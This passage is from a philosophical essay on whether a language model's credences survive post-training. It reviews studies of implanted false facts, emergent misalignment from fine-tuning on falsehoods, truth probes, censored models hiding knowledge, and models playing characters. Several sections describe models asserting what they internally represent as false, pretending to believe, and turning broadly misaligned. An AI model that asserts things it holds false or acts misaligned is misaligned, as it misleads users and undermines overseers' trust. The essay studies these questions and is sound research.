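Tan and colleagues' results support their conclusion that post-training does not entirely destroy calibration information. But an engineer's ability to recover credences does not by itself show that the model still holds them.

There is a reasonable case for taking that step. M and c are the same for every question, so differences between recovered values must come from the post-trained model's own activations. Neural networks also routinely multiply activations by matrices, so the model would not need elaborate machinery to use the information. And if the expressed credence always has three times the log odds of the recovered one, evidence that raises one will raise the other.

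People make a similar correction for friends who exaggerate. Suppose a woman says she is 93% sure a restaurant is open but would pay at most 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is open. Her friends learn to discount what she says, and they are right to put her credence at 0.70.

Post-trained models can sometimes be prompted to report lower confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Models were more confident in an answer presented as their own, by 16 to 27 points on average depending on how the confidence question was worded. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points. Attributing the answer to the user, which requires no access to the base models, improved calibration and narrowed the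 gap with them.

This shows that the model is disposed to give other figures besides the inflated one. It doesn't show that the lower figure is the old credence, because anything that reduces an overconfident model's confidence will tend to improve its calibration. The lower figures were also incoherent. Across four answers of which only one could be right, they added up to between 135% and 243% on average, depending on the wording.

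One argument against treating the recovered values as the model's current credences is that recovering them requires very little. Someone could print out the post-trained model's expressed credences, divide the log odds by three and obtain the old values. With that rule, the printout would contain all the information needed, but nobody would say that the printout has a credence of 0.70. A lawful relation between two numbers lets an observer calculate one from the other even if only one of them is a credence.

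BaseCal-Proj faces a more specific difficulty because it reads the final layer. In a standard language model, only the output layer uses final-layer activations, which it turns into token probabilities. The post-trained model's output layer produces the overconfident figure, and the better one appears only when an engineer substitutes M, c and the base model's output layer. The model has no later stage that could use the recovered value. The same information may exist in earlier layers, where the model could use it, but BaseCal-Proj's success does not establish that.

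The example of the exaggerating friend doesn't help here, because we put her credence at 0.70 based on what she would pay for the ticket. If she would pay 93 cents, her credence is 0.93, even if someone who knew her years ago could work out what it used to be. Similarly, if everything that depends on a state inside the network operates as if p were 93% likely, a functionalist has no reason to say that the state's strength is still 0.70. Dividing by three would give 0.70, but on this view that is a fact about the model's history.

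### What use of the old value would look like

The most direct evidence would be choices that fit the recovered value better than the expressed one. Suppose the recovered credence is 0.70 and the expressed credence is 0.93. An experimenter could give the model 1 point for a correct "yes", deduct 5 points for a wrong one, and give 0 for declining. With a credence of 0.70, answering "yes" has an expected value of 0.70 − 5 × 0.30 = −0.80, so the model should decline. With 0.93, the expected value is 0.58, so it should answer. Smolin and Wilder found that highly capable models switch choices close to the thresholds that stated stakes imply, so this is a fair test for such models.

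The credence inferred for the related proposition q provides another test. A credence of 0.70 in p implies a credence of 0.69 in q, as before, and 0.93 in p implies about 0.85 in q.

A match between the recovered value and the model's choices could still be a coincidence, or the result of some other state. The experimenter should therefore intervene as in the steering tests of the truth direction, with the same random controls, and look for a change in a middle layer that lowers the recovered value but leaves the direct answer at 0.93. The model would be using the information that the engineer recovers if it then declined more bets and lowered its estimate of q, but not if only the recovered value changed.

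For the running example, the experimenter would first have to show that there is an old value to recover. They would collect propositions on which post-training reversed the base model's verdict, leave them out when fitting M and c, and compare the recovered and original credences one by one. The comparison should cover several wordings of each proposition, because models can give very different distributions of answers to questions that mean the same thing (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping from Meaning*). If the projection gave values near 0.05 for p, it would have recovered at most the base model's general scale of confidence. If it gave values near 0.70, something in the activations would still distinguish p from the propositions that the base model had always rejected, and the tests of choice, inference and intervention could show whether the model uses it.

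## Models trained to assert what they had represented as false

In the running example, post-training reverses a model's answer about p, which leaves open whether its credence changed too. Two teams have deliberately produced such reversals by getting models to assert falsehoods, most of which the models had previously represented as false. They then looked for the original belief in the models' other behaviour and in their activations.

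### Implanting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The least plausible, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradict basic knowledge. Others are false but conceivable, such as the claim that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, when they rejected it. A few concern events that the model may not have read about because they are too recent, so they are of little use for testing whether an old credence survives.

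For each false fact, Slocum and colleagues described a world in which it was true, then tried three ways of getting the model to accept it. The simplest was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 that another model had written. The second was to edit selected weights directly so that, for example, the model associates baking a cake with 450°F instead of 350°F. The third was to fine-tune the model on 40,000 synthetic news articles, textbooks and other documents written as if the false fact were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

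They measured what they call belief depth in three ways: whether the model used the fact in related tasks, whether it held on to the fact when challenged, and whether it represented the fact internally as it represents real knowledge. For the cake example, the related tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's equipment budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Prompted and document-trained models generally used the false fact in these tasks, though less often when it was very implausible. Directly edited models mostly did not use it, and they also did badly on the other two measures.

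Prompted models and document-trained models responded differently when challenged. In one test, Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and asked it to answer according to what it actually believed. In another, a second model argued against the falsehood over several turns. Prompted models often abandoned the falsehood. When asked to find the mistake in a text about the Kansas vote, the prompted model replied that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment and gave the amendment's real name. The document-trained model missed the mistake and repeated that the amendment had passed.

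Document training was less successful with falsehoods that contradict basic knowledge. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Like Ben, who knows the bridge is closed and drives towards it anyway, this model only partly fits the pattern for a belief. The probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions predicted fairly well how successful document training would be, accounting for nearly 60% of the variation between falsehoods on most tests.

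A model that gives up a falsehood under pressure has not necessarily returned to an old belief. Document-trained models became much less likely to assert the falsehood when a simulated web search gave them a detailed account of the truth. But a search result supporting the falsehood similarly swayed the original model, which had no implanted falsehood. Models seem to give such documents a lot of weight, whatever they believed before. It is more revealing when a model supplies the truth after being told only to be suspicious, as the prompted model did with the Kansas result.

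Slocum and colleagues also tested whether document-trained models were only pretending to believe the false facts. They put these models, and an ordinary model they had told to pretend, in situations where acting on the false fact would cause real harm. For the more plausible facts, the pretending model dropped the falsehood much more often than the document-trained models did. The test is close to the bets with stated stakes that a dispositionalist would want, and the result suggests that document training had changed what the models relied on as well as what they said.

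### What the probes found

For the third measure, Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe on statements about unrelated subjects. They applied it to pairs of answers, one matching the implanted false claim and one matching the truth. A claim passed if the probe classified the answer matching it as true and the other answer as false. Claims implanted by training on documents usually passed unless they were very implausible, and so did claims supplied in a prompt.

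For prompted facts, the probe's reading reversed even though a prompt leaves every weight unchanged and the model could still produce the truth when challenged. In the terms used for human belief, the prompt changed the model's occurrent state but not its standing one. A reversed reading after fine-tuning could likewise reflect how the model treats a statement in the present context, and the old belief might still be available in another context.

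Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and looked for one direction that separated true from false across all 60 subjects. They trained the probe on 59 subjects at a time and tested it on the one left out. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. Among those implanted by training on documents, it missed only the ones about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier news events, a group that includes the Kansas vote.

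Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter probe does not show that the model disbelieved the facts it flagged. They examined a probe direction of this kind and found that some of its components responded to false claims or hypothetical scenarios, which would count against belief, while others responded to whether something was normal or unusual. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may partly have detected how the model had learned the facts. Someone who learns of an election result from a sensational newspaper may remember it as shocking and still believe it.

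*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether a belief was successfully implanted requires essentially the same methods as finding out what any other model believes. Implanting a belief therefore does not by itself tell experimenters what the model believes, so they cannot rely on it alone to check their instruments.

### Training on wrong answers

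Fine-tuning a model on harmful material in one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, can make it give malicious or unethical answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless falsehoods can have the same effect, depending on how strongly the model disbelieves them.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues collected wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. A model wrote the answers and then rewrote them three times, making them more wrong each time. Another model rated the results, and the researchers sorted them into five levels. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, a mildly wrong answer was Madrid and an extreme one was that it floats in the Gulf of Mexico. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level separately.

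The more wrong the training answers were, the more often the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. With arithmetic, the rate rose from 4% for the mildest errors to over 60% for the most extreme. The model's general abilities hardly declined, so damage to the network doesn't fully explain the result.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then measured the model's beliefs on new questions from the same subjects, using open answers, a truth probe and a six-option multiple-choice test. The six options were the true answer and one wrong answer from each level. The researchers averaged over different option orders so that a preference for a particular letter would not affect the result. Before fine-tuning, the probe and the multiple-choice test agreed. Both separated the truth more clearly from answers that were more wrong.

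After fine-tuning, the measures no longer agreed. The model's open answers were false, and about as wrong as the answers it was trained on, but in multiple choice it still favored the true answer. The probe was worse than before at separating the truth from falsehoods about as wrong as the training answers, and the more wrong those answers were, the worse it did.

This is awkward for the dispositional criterion because the model's dispositions conflict. A model that says the Eiffel Tower is in London but picks Paris from a list is disposed to do both. We need a reason to count the choice from the list as its real opinion, and it isn't enough that the choice is correct. Smolin and Wilder found that a single number could predict 16 kinds of output from highly capable models, but those models had not been fine-tuned to answer one kind of question falsely.

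The representational criterion does not settle the question either, because a weaker probe reading does not show that the old state is gone. The probe suggests that the internal signal for truth has weakened, but the same network produces the multiple-choice preference, so something in its activations must still distinguish Paris from London by the time it chooses a letter. The probe may no longer detect this information because the truth direction rotated, as Sturgeon and colleagues found in other misaligned models. Or the model may process a statement differently when it reads it as an assertion than when it compares it with alternatives.

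These results are also less informative about any one credence because the questions were new. Training may have taught the model to give false answers about sports and trivia in general, which need not have changed its credence about a question it had not seen. The multiple-choice test required a letter, a format that training hardly covered, so this way of answering may not have carried over to it.

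Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, describe a similar conflict where there was no reason for concealment. They taught eight models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and later replaced the answers with new ones. When asked an open question, the models gave the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked whether a particular answer was correct, they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state and find it unsurprising, since the new training sentences contained no statement that the old answer was wrong.

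Under Hofweber and colleagues' formula, a model in this state could have a credence near 1 in each of two rival answers. Calling one its true belief and the other a lie would be misleading. Recognition and recall can change at different rates, so if the model still prefers the true answer in multiple choice, that is weak evidence of concealment unless it also uses that answer in its reasoning or decisions.

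### One fact reversed in two ways

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' second set of experiments is closer to the running example because it changes one fact at a time. They used 12 facts, including the result of the Brexit referendum and Germany's legalisation of cannabis. They included a fact only if, according to the probe, the untrained model already represented it as true. The candidates that failed this test all concerned events after the model's training data ended.

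They taught the model each falsehood in two ways. For the instructed version, they prompted a model to write incorrect answers about, say, Britain and the European Union, always as if Remain had won, and never to admit that this was false. For the immersive version, the prompt described a world in which Remain had won, along with the consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true. Both versions covered the same kinds of question at similar length.

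The researchers removed these prompts before fine-tuning, so the model being trained saw only questions and answers, never an instruction to lie or a description of the alternative world. Any difference between the two versions therefore had to come from the answers. The instructed version also differs in this way from an experiment by Slocum and colleagues, who trained a model on conversations that each began with an instruction to pretend. Their model stopped asserting the falsehood when they removed that instruction for testing, so it had learned to assert it when told to pretend. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' models asserted the falsehood without being told to.

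To measure how much of the original belief remained, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues defined the "surviving belief in the true fact" as

surviving belief = (average probe score for true statements − average probe score for false statements) / s,

where the statements are about the fact in question and s is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. If the true statements average 1.5, the false ones 0.5 and s is 0.5, the surviving belief is 2. A negative value means that the probe rates the falsehood as more true than the truth.

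Like other probe scores, this margin is not a credence. It also does not measure how much of the original belief is left, since a fact whose margin fell from 4 to 2 gets the same value as one whose margin stayed at 2. If the margin is near 0, the model might represent both versions as true, as in Davidson and colleagues' multi-verse state, or it might represent neither as true.

Among models trained on the instructed version, those with a stronger surviving belief gave more misaligned answers. The correlation was 0.96 on a set of unrelated questions written by the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, and 0.77 on another set named after the UK's AI Security Institute. The 0.96 seems to leave out a fact about Pluto, which produced more misalignment than expected from its margin. With so few facts, the true correlation behind the 0.77 could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.35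 and 0.93.

The immersive version produced less misalignment for all 12 facts on the first set of questions and for 11 on the second, where the two versions tied for a fact about mitochondria. It also left most models with a negative margin, so according to the probe, the falsehood had usually displaced the truth. The two versions therefore taught models to state the same falsehoods but left them in different internal states.

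### Applying the criteria

The table gives the most reasonable verdict on the original, true belief in each condition.

| How the model came to assert the falsehood | Dispositional criterion | Representational criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Persists, since it returns under challenge | Persists in the weights |
| Documents, plausible falsehood | Mostly gone | Probably gone |
| Documents, falsehood that contradicts basic knowledge | In between | Unclear |
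| Graded wrong answers | In between | Unclear |
| Single fact, instructed version | Gone from the model's answers | Information remains for some facts |
| Single fact, immersive version | Gone from the model's answers | Probably gone for most facts |

The usual verdicts are wrong in several rows. A prompted model keeps most of its old dispositions, while training on documents and the immersive version can both reverse the internal state.

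The dispositional and representational criteria come closest to disagreeing about the instructed version, where a model may state that Remain won and still represent Leave's victory as true. The margin establishes only that the information is still in the model. It does not establish that the information still affects what the model infers about, for example, passport checks or trade. If it did, the credence could persist on the representational criterion, and a dispositionalist would have some reason to say that the old belief partly persists.

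Political censorship is a less artificial example. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Qwen3 models that often state falsehoods about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly. The models answered truthfully more often when prompts left out the usual chat format or included a few examples of other questions and answers. They seem to have kept the old disposition in some settings, which is better evidence than a probe reading that the credence persists on the dispositional criterion. However, a model imitating an uncensored text could give the same answers.

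### Does the surviving state cause the misalignment?

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that misalignment comes from the inconsistency between what a model asserts and what it still represents as true. If so, the surviving state would help cause the misalignment, which would strengthen the case for calling it a belief. Comparing the two versions gives this idea some support, because the fact is the same in both, so the result can't be due to some facts being more disturbing than others.

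But the margin cannot be the whole explanation, because at the same level of surviving belief, misalignment rose more slowly for the immersive version than for the instructed one. The probe results were also related to misalignment in opposite ways. Across the 12 facts, misalignment was higher where the probe still separated truth from falsehood well, but in the graded experiments it was higher where the probe separated them less well. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe both patterns as internal inconsistency, but in one case the probe results conflict with the model's assertions and in the other with its multiple-choice answers.

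The strength of the original belief could also explain the correlation across facts. A fact the model holds firmly may leave a larger margin after training. It may also require larger changes to the weights before the model will deny it, and those changes may do more damage elsewhere. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the target task before they become misaligned, and that stopping early usually avoids the problem while keeping over 90% of task performance. If the extra training causes the harm, the surviving state could be a by-product of a firmly held belief and not a cause of the misalignment.

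Similarity between the training data and the test questions may also matter. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test question was from the training questions in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned model tended to give more malicious answers to closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. This could explain some of the differences between facts. It is less likely to explain the gap between the instructed and immersive versions, because both used the same question templates and so should be about equally close to the test questions.

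The wording of the answers is more likely to explain that gap. When Li and colleagues changed the format of training examples, for instance from advice to computer code, but kept the content the same, misalignment fell by about half on average. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that an apparently rapid recovery from misalignment mostly disappeared once they controlled for response length. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did match length, but a simple classifier using only word counts still told their two versions apart 89% of the time. It did much worse on facts it had not seen, so word counts gave no general sign of the more harmful version. The model might still have responded to subtler differences.

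Alternatively, the answers may teach the model to behave like a certain kind of character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) identified a "toxic persona" direction in GPT-4o. Steering the original model toward it caused misalignment, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed the misalignment. Answers written under an instruction to mislead might carry traces of a dishonest character, which the trained model then adopts more generally. That could explain why the instructed version is worse even if the surviving belief plays no part.

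The persona account also has problems. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that the two versions scored similarly on most character traits, including dishonesty. Only sycophancy was clearly higher in the instructed version for every fact they examined, perhaps only because the prompt demanded compliance. Li and colleagues also found that prompting a model to be evil did not produce the relation between distance and malice that fine-tuning did, and they reject the idea that fine-tuning simply switches the model to an evil persona.

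Wang and colleagues' results also count against the claim that more disbelief means more misalignment. Training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice, which a model should more easily recognise as false. This may be partly because models trained on obvious errors more often gave absurd answers, which the researchers classed as incoherent instead of misaligned. Even so, the result suggests that the relation found in Qwen depends on the kind of falsehood or on how researchers score the answers.

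Interventions are better evidence about causes than correlations. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama model that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Steering it along an honesty direction taken from the original model reduced this to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method, so something related to honesty affects misalignment. But this direction influences the model's answers in general, so the result doesn't show that the model's retained state for any particular fact contributes to the misalignment.

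Even if a surviving belief contributes to misalignment, it may do so only during training. Suppose that rewarding a model for saying Remain won, while it represents this as false, strengthens a general tendency to deceive. Once that tendency exists, the model could give misaligned answers about other subjects without using its representation of the referendum result. That representation would have helped cause the tendency but would play no part in producing the answers, so the misalignment would give a functionalist no reason to count it as a belief.

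An experimenter could separate these possibilities by changing only the state for the referendum after training, so that the model represents Remain's victory as true. If the model then gave fewer misaligned answers, and equally large changes to its states for other facts had no such effect, the surviving state would have still been contributing to those answers. If misaligned answers remained as common as before, the state might have mattered only during training, or not at all.

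## Whether the credence belongs to the network or to the character it plays

A fine-tuned model may write that Remain won the Brexit referendum while its activations still mark Leave's victory as true. One could compare the model to an actor who, while playing Ptolemy, says that the sun goes round the earth without believing it. If the comparison is right, the network in the running example may have kept its credence of 0.70 in p, while the assistant character it plays has a credence of 0.05. But philosophers disagree about what in a language model, if anything, could have a credence.

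### The network, the character and the conversation

The best-known version of the comparison with acting is in *Role play with large language models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and two co-authors. They argued that we should understand a chatbot's statements as lines spoken by a character it is playing, instead of attributing human mental states to the system. On this view, the network can produce a vast range of characters but is not itself any of them.

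Marks and colleagues develop the idea into the persona selection model. During pre-training, a network learns to simulate many characters, because predicting a speech or a forum quarrel requires some model of the people in it. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, who gives the answers in a chat. Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing beliefs to the network, but think it sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, much as we discuss what people in a novel believe. They leave open whether anything lies behind the character. On the "operating system" view, the network merely runs a simulation and has no aims of its own, while on the "actor" view, another human-like character is playing the Assistant.

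A third candidate is the single conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers avoids the question of whether models really believe anything by speaking of "quasi-beliefs". A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes p. Chalmers denies that the network has quasi-beliefs, and *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin 2026) sets out his reasons. A model, meaning an architecture with a set of weights, is an abstract object. It does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs fits it. Hardware is no better, since one conversation may move between data centres and one processor may handle many conversations. Chalmers instead chooses the thread, a series of computations in which each takes over the text of the conversation from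 the one before. A thread continues even if the company switches to another model halfway through.

Goldstein and Lederman reach a similar view in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). They are interpretationists, who hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its actions well enough. They attribute beliefs to a model as it runs in one conversation, and predict its behaviour from the aims of being helpful, honest and harmless, together with any goals in the prompt. Smolin and Wilder's finding that a model's estimates shift during a single line of reasoning is also a reason to distinguish the conversation from the network.

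Beckmann and Butlin add a mechanical argument, against Chalmers, that a change of model produces a new mind. As a model processes a conversation, it stores numbers for each token and uses them in the computations for later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the computation at the 101st token draws on 64,000 such links to earlier tokens. These links carry more information than the words themselves. When Claude had to find a rhyme for "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the new line began and influenced the words leading up to it. If a different model took over mid-line, it would have to process the text again with its own weights, and might end the line with "habit" instead.

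Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously two views based on characters. The first is that a conversation contains a new mind whenever a new character takes over. The second is that a character is the same mind wherever a given model produces it. On the second view, a user who lost her account and got the same model to produce the same character again would have recovered the mind she knew, although it remembered nothing about her. Beckmann and Butlin do not choose between these two views and the view that each conversation with a model is one mind.

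### What happens to the 0.70 on each view

A credence can persist only if whatever has it persists too, which makes the choice of holder matter before either criterion comes into play.

| Holder | Does it last through post-training? | What the fall from 0.70 to 0.05 could be |
|---|---|---|
| The network, defined by its exact weights | No | A difference between two networks |
| The network, as something that survives changes to its weights | Yes | A changed credence, or an unexpressed one |
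| The assistant character | Only if the base model already contained it | A change of mind, or none at all |
| A conversation with one model | No | A difference between earlier and later conversations |

The network's credences can survive fine-tuning only under the looser definition of the network. Nothing that exists only within a conversation with the base model can carry a credence through post-training, except, in principle, Chalmers's threads. If a company replaced the base model with the post-trained one between two replies, the same thread would continue, but its quasi-credence would drop from 0.70 to 0.05 without any new evidence.

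If the credence belongs to the assistant character, whether it survives post-training depends on what the base model contained. Developers made early assistants without any post-training, in one case by showing a base model 14 sample conversations with a helpful assistant. Something like the character was therefore available before post-training, and its credence may have differed from the base model's overall estimate.

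Suppose the base model's answers about p come from two kinds of character, one that says "yes" 95% of the time and one that says it 5% of the time. If the first kind supplies 72% of the answers, the overall share of "yes" is 0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.05, or about 0.70. If post-training then makes the model always play the second kind, the share falls to 0.05, even though neither kind's credence in p has changed. The 0.70 would then have been an average across characters rather than any character's credence.

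Marks and colleagues discuss a real case of this sort, in which a model that learned to use archaic names for birds also began to state that the United States has 38 states, though the training supplied no evidence about the number of states. Their explanation is that the network came to place the Assistant in the nineteenth century. If so, the network's estimate about the speaker changed, while its estimate of the number of states could have stayed the same. An experimenter could look for something similar in the running example by asking the base model about p after the sample conversations. An answer near 0.05 would suggest that post-training had selected a character who already denied p.

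### When a network and its character can disagree

Chalmers rejects the comparison with acting, at least for the Assistant. In an exchange described in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, he says that Claude "realizes" the Assistant and does not role-play it. Jack Lindsey asks whether the model also realizes John F. Kennedy when it completes a transcript with Kennedy's lines. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* replies that the facts fit the Assistant character but not Kennedy. Users send the Assistant requests and computers run its code, but a simulated Kennedy can't telephone his wife, and he knows more programming languages than Kennedy would. This is a good reason to expect training to make the Assistant's beliefs about itself fairly accurate, but it is no reason to expect the same for p, because if raters dislike p, nothing else in a chat need correct the Assistant's denials of it.

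The comparison with acting works for people because actors have lives off stage, where they act on their own beliefs. Similarly, the woman who praises harvest figures at work buys extra flour on the way home. On the dispositional criterion, the network itself would have a credence of 0.70 only if it had dispositions that fit 0.70 and did not merely belong to another character.

An example from Marks and colleagues suggests a test for such a pattern. A character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have written the mistake on purpose or may believe it herself. A reader might find out by reading on, since an author who knew better could have the character's thermometer read 100°C. An experimenter could likewise have the network write stories in which various characters bet on p, and count how often p turns out to be true. Fiction has its own conventions, so the experimenter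 would need to compare p with other propositions that the base model held at 0.70. If p turned out to be true about as often as those propositions, whoever was speaking, the network would have a disposition that was not just the Assistant's.

Marks and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether post-training changes the network's behaviour outside the Assistant's turns. Given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the request as part of a data file and continued it, much as a base model would. In another test, a user's message promised a harmless dice problem if a coin landed heads and a request for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.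 The post-trained model was writing in the user's voice, so the Assistant's preferences had apparently affected the network's prediction about the coin. A credence of 0.05 trained into the Assistant might also affect what the network predicts outside the Assistant's turns.

The representational criterion requires a state for p that stays at 0.70 while different characters speak. The network must also use that state, for example to predict how a character who wrongly denies p will get into trouble. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, give a reason to doubt that such stable states always exist. They trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers in Gemma 3 27B, then replayed a conversation in which a model comes to claim that it is conscious. The probe's readings for basic science facts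 hardly changed, but those for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" reversed. In a scripted argument between two models, one claiming consciousness and one denying it, the readings swung back and forth.

These reversals don't all show a change of mind about one proposition, because "you" may refer to a different character each time. That doesn't so easily explain why the readings also reversed on questions related to a conversation about the spiritual power of chakras. Adaptation was much weaker when the context was explicitly a science-fiction story, which is closer to what we'd expect of an author. The science facts are the encouraging comparison for p, but p might behave like the chakra questions once the conversation is about p.

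### Training a model to play Darwin

Sturgeon and colleagues tested the comparison with acting more directly. They had models play 15 historical characters, including ten real people, such as Darwin, and five figures typical of an era. For each character, they collected 120 false statements the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light, and 120 false statements the character would have rejected.

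Sturgeon and colleagues induced the characters in four ways. Two used only the prompt, which either described the character or contained up to 32 autobiographical questions and answers. The third was ordinary fine-tuning on 300 answers in the character's voice. The fourth, a deeper kind of character training, began with a short constitution describing the character's outlook. The model learned to prefer answers that fit the constitution over its own out-of-character answers, and then learned from the character's reflections on itself. For comparison, they also studied models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice.

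They measured the effects with a truth probe, again on a scale from 0 (the average false statement) to 1 (the average true one). Adapting the tests that Slocum and colleagues used for implanted facts, they also wrote a false claim into the model's side of the conversation and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they checked whether the model reasoned from the claim when answering a related question. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

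| Training | Movement of false claims towards "true" | Claims defended | Related answers consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary character fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The 0.05 in the table is a distance on the probe's scale, unrelated to the credence of 0.05 in the running example.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the models behaved much like actors. They answered questions about their identity in character 98% of the time, but usually gave up the character's false beliefs at the first challenge, often without leaving the role. When challenged on true statements that the character would have accepted, they defended them 65% of the time, so they weren't simply quick to back down. Prompts also changed what the models said but had little effect on the probe's readings. On both criteria,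 the models seem to have largely kept the beliefs they had before taking on these roles.

In the other two rows, the models behaved similarly under challenge, with rates of 62% and 56%, but the claims moved more than twice as far internally after training on bad medical advice as after character training. The gap remained when the character models were trained on as many examples as the misaligned ones.

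The size of that gap is less certain than it appears in the table. The 0.28 is for claims about historical evils, such as denials of atrocities, while the 56% and 82% cover 13 categories of claim, some of them neutral. The figure for deeper character training also depends on which layer the probe reads. On a closely related measure, which subtracts the movement of falsehoods the character would have rejected, Sturgeon and colleagues report 0.12 at layer 30 and 0.20 at layer 56. Even a movement of 0.28 is little more than a quarter of the distance from the average falsehood to the average truth, so it does not show that the misaligned model came to represent denials of atrocities as true.

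Some evidence suggests that the probe tracks something the models use. Models with ordinary character fine-tuning had about a 7% chance of defending a claim that scored one standard deviation below the probe's average, and about a 27% chance of defending one that scored one standard deviation above it. But the correlation is weak, and Sturgeon and colleagues did not test whether altering the state for a claim would change the defence.

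Sturgeon and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, so their experiment doesn't show whether an assistant keeps its base model's credences. It also doesn't show whether the network or the Assistant was playing the role. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish shallow roles, such as Darwin, from deeper characters, such as the Assistant, and suggest that the roles sit on top of the characters. Perhaps the Assistant was playing Darwin and kept its own beliefs about aether. In that case the results support a difference between two characters, not the difference between the Assistant and the underlying network that the running example needs.

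### Self-beliefs that outlast a role

If a belief remains when the role changes, that is some evidence that it belongs to something more general than the role. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each set of about 340 reactions expressed one of six beliefs about the self, such as being incapable or being lovable. The prompt described the model as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor.

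Wu and colleagues then used a questionnaire that offered six replies to each situation, one for each belief, and treated the reply with the highest average log probability per token as the model's answer. On kinds of question that the training had not covered, the models chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training. When the researchers removed the counselling prompt, or told the model that it was a helpful assistant, the shift was 44 to 88% as large.

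Models trained to regard themselves as incapable also chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained to regard themselves as capable, on questions that both could answer. Without that option, both got about the same number of questions right. A model's belief about itself can apparently stop it from giving answers it still has the information to give. Someone who took "I don't know" as a sign of middling credence would therefore underestimate these models.

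It is less clear that the trained belief was about the self, or that any one character held it. The models' judgements about other people, including one who never appeared in training, changed about as much as their judgements about themselves. Wu and colleagues also measured how probable each reply was after a neutral opening and subtracted that from its score. After this correction, the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. Much of what carried over between roles may have been a tendency to produce certain replies in any situation. The study didn't use a truth probe, so it can't show whether a state with the functional role of a belief carried over too.

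### Whether the character is only a pattern of output

Talk of the Assistant's credence may also describe only the text the network produces. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the lasting conversational partner an illusion, because different data centres may process successive steps of a conversation, linked only by the transcript. *Fictionalism about Personas* treats personas as fictional characters that the model generates. On that view, the Assistant's credence of 0.05 would be like Hamlet's suspicion of his uncle, which helps us follow the play but isn't anyone's actual state of mind.

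Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that a pattern may be all that belief requires. They rely on Daniel Dennett's idea that a pattern is real if it allows a more efficient description of the data than listing every detail. In the film *Cast Away*, the stranded Chuck treats a volleyball called Wilson as a friend. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, the two would have no reason to agree about what Wilson thinks, because the ball does nothing that could correct their guesses. But two users who tested the same chatbot character could correct their guesses against its answers and come to agree. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, similarly argue that belief is undemanding enough to attribute to chatbots unless there is a specific reason not to.

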